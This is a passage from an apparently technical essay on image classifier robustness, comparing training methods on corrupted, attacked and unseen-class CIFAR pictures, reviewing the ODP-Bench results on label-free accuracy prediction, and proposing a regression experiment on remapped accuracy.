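Spratling used a form of failure detection to compare training methods across several kinds of picture. The network succeeds on a known-class picture if it accepts the picture and labels it correctly, or rejects it when the label would have been wrong. It succeeds on a picture from an unseen class only if it rejects the picture. The table shows the results for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified ordinary pictures.

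| Training | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked | Unseen classes | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% |
| With added noise | 89.2% | 84.9% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% |
| RegMixup | 93.3% | 82.2% | 14.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% |

PixMix repeatedly mixes training pictures with fractals or altered copies of themselves, and RegMixup blends pairs of training pictures. The unrecognisable pictures include noise, random blobs and scrambled photographs.

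On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised the score on corrupted pictures by 4 points and lowered the score on unseen classes by almost 23. PixMix raised both scores, so improving one doesn't necessarily lower the other. On CIFAR-100, training with noise raised the unseen-class score from 42.4% to 46.7% at the same threshold, but AUROC fell on two of the three unseen collections. Across the five methods, the correlation between the corrupted and unseen-class scores works out at 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100, but neither figure is reliable with so few methods.

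Spratling also tested six published networks that were among the best on an existing robustness benchmark for CIFAR-10. Their scores on ordinary pictures were all between 91.6% and 94.2%, so comparing them roughly controls for ordinary accuracy. The network with the best score on corrupted pictures, 89.7%, had the worst score on unseen classes, 56.4%. Across all six, the correlation between these two scores was about zero. The sample is small and the scores on corrupted pictures varied by less than 4 points, but the results don't support the idea that robust networks also handle unseen classes well.

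It is unclear how far this carries over to remapping, because Spratling measured rejection. He suggests that a network trained to tolerate changes in appearance is likely to classify more unknown objects with high confidence. That would lower its rejection score, but it might raise its remapped accuracy if the tolerance leads it to classify an unseen truck as an automobile. Networks that do better on corrupted images could therefore be worse at rejection and still have higher remapped accuracy. Also, many of Spratling's unseen images, such as textures and house numbers, have no similar CIFAR-10 label to be remapped to.

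### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods try to predict accuracy on shifted pictures more directly, by running the model on those pictures without using their labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of these methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of them text. None of the ten uses unseen classes. One counts how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, another checks whether its predicted label stays the same when the picture changes slightly, and a third uses agreement between models.

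For each collection, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method ranks the models in order of true accuracy and −1 if it ranks them in reverse order. They called a method effective on a collection if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Collection | Type of shift | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
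| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 9 |
| NICO++ | background | 9 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic style | 4 |
| ImageNet-A | pictures chosen to fool a classifier | 1 |
| Waterbirds | background tied to the label in training | 1 |
| CelebA | sex tied to hair colour in training | 0 |

The two background collections resemble the road detector to different degrees. NICO++ changes the setting, but nearly all the methods still ranked the models well. In the Waterbirds training set, most waterbirds appear over water, and the test uses waterbirds on land. One method had a correlation of −0.96 on that test, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

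Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident when they rely on a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women labels blond men "not blond" with high confidence. The methods worked much better when the researchers compared groups without such a strong shortcut in a different dataset.

These methods had access to the shifted pictures, and most of them still failed when a shortcut stopped working. A remapping test has less information, because it includes no shifted pictures of known classes. It could conceivably detect something that the other methods miss, but if the unseen classes share the shortcut, as when trucks and automobiles both appear on roads, it is more likely to give a higher score to a network that uses the shortcut.

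### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test of the weaker claim would measure remapped accuracy, shifted accuracy and ordinary accuracy on the same large set of networks. With $R_i$, $S_i$ and $A_i$ for the three scores of network $i$, the experimenter could fit

$$S_i = a + b A_i + c R_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $c$ shows whether networks with the same ordinary accuracy differ in shifted accuracy according to how they label unseen classes. The remapped score should be the amount above each network's shuffled baseline.

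Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 86 independent networks, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 30. Copies of one design with different random starting points are not fully independent, so the set should include many designs and training methods. The experimenter should also estimate $c$ separately within each family of models, to avoid the problem with CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers.

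Every network should be tested on the same unseen classes, preferably 30 or more. The targets should be fixed in advance by several methods, such as people's choices, a shared superclass and a reference classifier. If $c$ were positive only with the reference classifier's targets, it would probably be because some networks resemble that classifier. The shifted pictures should cover corruptions, drawings and changed backgrounds separately, because a link with one may not hold for the others. None of the networks being compared should be used to select the pictures.

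To test whether a network relies on roads as a shortcut, the experimenter can also cut trucks out of their photographs and paste them onto fields, carpets and water. The Waterbirds dataset was made in the same way with birds. If the network labels trucks "automobile" only when they are on roads, its remapped accuracy should drop sharply on the edited pictures.

Much of this experiment wouldn't require new training. Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes 109 public ImageNet classifiers and several shifted versions of ImageNet, and Sariyildiz and colleagues have already measured how similar 5,146 unseen classes are to their closest known class. The experimenter would have to exclude classifiers that saw those classes in pretraining, choose the target labels and run the rest on the unseen pictures. If $c$ were close to zero under every mapping, with a narrow margin of error, remapped accuracy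 would add little to ordinary accuracy for predicting performance on shifted pictures.
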